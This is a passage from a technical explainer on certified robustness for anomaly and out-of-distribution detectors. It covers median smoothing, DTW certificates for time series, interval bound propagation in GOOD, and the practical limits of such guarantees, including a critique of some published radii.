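$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \;\le\; h_{0.5}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

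where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the two percentiles are the 31st and the 69th. An alarm therefore stands if the 31st percentile of the noisy scores is above the threshold, and a decision not to raise an alarm stands if the 69th percentile is below it.

The proof is another Lipschitz argument. For any fixed score y, let q(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x scores y or less. An earlier theorem shows that σΦ⁻¹(q(x)) is 1-Lipschitz for any detector. Let y be the 69th percentile of the noisy scores, so that σΦ⁻¹(0.69) is about 0.25. Changing x by 0.25 can reduce this value to zero at worst, where q = 0.5. At least half of the noisy copies then still score y or less, so the median can't rise above y. The lower bound follows in the same way.

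A developer who has already fixed the threshold can turn each noisy score into "alarm" or "no alarm" and take a vote after all. Cao and colleagues extended their diffusion-based detector, AdvRAD, in this way. The vote gives the same decision as the median and the same certified radius:

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{share of noisy copies on the winning side})$$

If 84% of the copies raise an alarm, for example, the radius is about σ. The median bounds the score itself, so the developer can change the threshold later or calculate a certified AUROC.

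The developer can test only a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee is statistical. If 1,000 tested copies all agree, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that at least 99.3% of all possible noisy copies would agree. This limits the guaranteed radius to about 2.46σ, however clear the decision is.

### Allowing for shifts in time

Euclidean distance can be misleading for time series as well. The sequences 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 contain the same spike one step apart, but their Euclidean distance is 1.41. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches or compresses the sequences to line them up, then measures the remaining difference, which is zero for these two sequences.

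Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, developed what they describe as the first certificate for this distance. It starts with median smoothing, which gives a Euclidean radius r, and converts this into a DTW radius in three steps:

1. For each time step, it finds the highest and lowest readings within w steps on either side. Together, these form an envelope around the sequence. By default, w is 4 and the sequence has 50 steps.
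2. It calculates the largest change at each step, Δᵢ, that keeps the reading inside the envelope, and combines these into R = √(ΣΔᵢ²). The proof treats changes inside the envelope as costing the attacker nothing.
3. If r is no larger than R, an attacker might leave the Euclidean radius at no cost, so there is no certificate. If r is larger, any sequence outside the Euclidean radius must also leave the envelope. The amount by which it does so, known as the Keogh lower bound, is never more than the DTW distance.

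The DTW radius e is therefore the smallest distance outside the envelope at which a sequence can reach the Euclidean radius. Liu and colleagues calculate it as

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$$

where M is the largest Δᵢ. This formula appears to overstate the protection, because it assumes that the attacker leaves the envelope at only one time step.

If four steps each have Δᵢ = 0.4, then M = 0.4 and R = 0.8, and for r = 1 the formula gives a radius of 0.32. But an attacker who changes all four readings by 0.5 reaches a Euclidean distance of 1 while going only 0.1 outside the envelope at each step, a combined distance of 0.2. In general, the smallest such distance is r − R. The printed radii are therefore probably too large, but the share of inputs with a certificate stays the same because both formulas are positive whenever r exceeds R.

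Some of the radii Liu and colleagues report also seem impossible with the stated settings. With σ = 0.5, 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the Euclidean radius can't exceed about 1.23, and the DTW radius can't be larger than that. Yet the paper reports maximum radii between 2.2 and 2.4 on three datasets.

The table gives some of their results at σ = 0.5:

| Dataset and detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, smoothed | Inputs certified | Mean radius, as printed |
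|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Water, Deep SVDD | 0.764 | 0.907 | 99.46% | 0.189 |
| Servers, Deep SVDD | 0.958 | 0.957 | 93.94% | 0.255 |
| Mars rover, COUTA | 0.993 | 0.966 | 55.92% | 0.057 |
| SWAN, TimesNet | 0.906 | 0.866 | 10.56% | 0.013 |
| Credit cards, COUTA | 0.900 | 0.300 | 99.86% | 0.232 |

Certification worked well on the water data, where smoothing also improved detection. It worked badly on SWAN, which has 38 channels and highly variable readings. Variable readings widen the envelope, which increases R and leaves fewer inputs with a certificate.

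The credit-card result shows the danger of judging a detector by its certificates. Almost every input had a certificate, but smoothing had made the detector worse than random guessing. A certificate proves that a decision won't change, but it doesn't prove that the decision is correct. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm would have an unlimited certified radius on every input.

Liu and colleagues also report certified F1 scores, which avoid this problem by counting only correct decisions that no permitted attack can change. They calculate separate scores for evasion and false alarms, at a fixed threshold. With σ = 1.0, COUTA's certified F1 score on satellite data was about 0.5 when an attacker could alter the data by a DTW distance of up to 0.2 to hide anomalies. This score is point-adjusted, so flagging any part of an anomalous period counts as detecting all of it, which makes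 the score more generous than an ordinary F1 score. It also relies on the printed radii.

They then attacked COUTA with a DTW budget of 1.0, well beyond most of the certified radii. On the UCR-1 dataset, the F1 score was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with ordinary smoothing and 0.948 with the new method. This is encouraging, but it is an attack test, not a guarantee. Converting a Euclidean radius into a DTW radius doesn't change the detector's decisions, so the improvement over ordinary smoothing must come from another difference between the methods, perhaps the use of the median.

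### Interval bounds for out-of-distribution detection

Some of the earliest guarantees of this kind were for OOD detection. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) describes a way to train classifiers to have low confidence on images that belong to none of their classes, even after an attacker has altered the images. The method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each part of a network can take when every pixel can change by up to ε.

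Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its highest possible value uses the largest a and the smallest b, which gives 1.9. Its lowest uses the opposite values, which gives 0.9. For a whole layer with weights W and constants c, the upper limit is

$$\overline{z}_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max(W,0)\,\overline{z}_{k-1} + \min(W,0)\,\underline{z}_{k-1} + c\right)$$

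where the bars above and below z mark the upper and lower limits for each layer. Swapping the two bars on the right gives the lower limit. Repeating this through the network gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence, which GOOD minimises during training on a large set of unrelated photographs.

The calculation is fast, but its bounds can be very loose because it treats the values in each layer as independent. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for a − a, even though a − a is always zero.

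In one example, the method proved that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee would stay below 22.7% if no pixel changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier trained with outlier exposure also had low confidence on the original photograph, but an attack within the same limit raised its confidence to a high level.

GOOD's best results were on a classifier for photographs of house numbers. With a budget of 0.03, the classifier had a guaranteed AUROC of at least 97.3% on three sets of unrelated photographs, and it still classified 96.3% of the house numbers correctly.

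Detecting unfamiliar objects with a CIFAR-10 classifier was harder. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, a version of GOOD that balanced accuracy and robustness had an AUROC of 85.6% without an attack and 48.2% under attack, with a guaranteed minimum of 42.3%. Outlier exposure scored 92.4% without an attack and 11.0% under attack, with no useful guarantee. GOOD lost little classification accuracy but was worse at detecting unperturbed outliers.

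When a digit classifier had to flag handwritten letters, GOOD's AUROC was 99.0% without an attack and 53.8% under attack, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3%. The perturbation budget was 0.3, large enough to alter the letters considerably. The true worst-case AUROC within that budget could be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%.

These guarantees cover only attacks on the outliers, so they don't protect against false alarms on normal images. The method also starts from a classifier with labelled classes, which most anomaly detectors lack.

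Later methods lost less accuracy and were more flexible. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes guarantees with almost no loss in classification or ordinary OOD detection. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) combines smoothing with a diffusion model that removes the added noise to certify standard OOD detectors.

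### Why certificates are hard to use

Guaranteeing robustness over a larger radius requires more smoothing noise, which can mask the signs of an anomaly along with any attack. When Liu and colleagues increased the noise level σ from 1.0 to 2.0 on the server data, COUTA's mean radius rose from 0.121 to 0.456, but its F1 score fell from 0.673 to 0.315.

This method can't certify factory photographs against per-pixel changes at a usable noise level. Protecting a 224 × 224 colour image against a change of 2/255 in every pixel value requires a Euclidean radius of about 3.0. With 1,000 copies, the standard deviation of the noise would have to be at least 1.2, which is more than the whole range from black to white and would hide a hairline crack. Better certificates for per-pixel changes might help.

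Smoothing is also slow. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies of each image, so their test took 2,000 times as much computation. If a detector takes 4 milliseconds per input, 1,000 copies take 4 seconds when processed one after another. That is fast enough for a water plant that records its sensors every ten seconds, but a fast production line would need much more computing power. OCSDF avoids the extra computation because its certificate needs only the ordinary score.

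The guarantee may be far weaker than the detector's actual robustness. In tests by Chiang and colleagues, smoothing lowered an object detector's average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects, from 48.66% to 31.93%. The guaranteed average precision under attack was only 4.21%, yet an attack within the same budget reduced recall by just 1.1%. A stronger attack might do more damage, but the large gap suggests that the guarantee is very conservative.

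A certificate also covers only the changes its distance measure allows for. A Euclidean radius of 0.3 gives no guarantee against an attacker who turns a part around or changes the lighting, if that alters the image by more than 0.3. The DTW certificate allows readings to shift by at most w steps. All these certificates hold only if the detector stays fixed, so they don't protect against poisoning. That protection requires separate limits on how much an attacker can change the model.

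#### Anomalies that score low from the start

A certificate can guarantee that an anomaly stays detected only if the detector recognises it in the first place. In the earlier example of a PCA detector for a pipe with two meters, the unsquared reconstruction error is the distance from the line on which the two readings are equal, so it is exactly 1-Lipschitz. The small leak scores about 0.71 on this scale. If the threshold is 0.5, no change to the readings smaller than 0.2 can hide the leak.

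But the unprecedented flow of 50 litres per second at both ends still scores zero, so the detector raises no alarm, and the certificate proves that no change smaller than 0.5 would trigger one.

OCSDF is designed to avoid such gaps by training on artificial points from all around the normal data. If those points filled all the space outside the normal region and training succeeded perfectly, every anomaly outside the region would get a positive score. With thousands of dimensions, no practical number of points can fill that space. A developer can measure the certified miss rate on known anomalies, but the result doesn't extend to untested kinds of anomaly.
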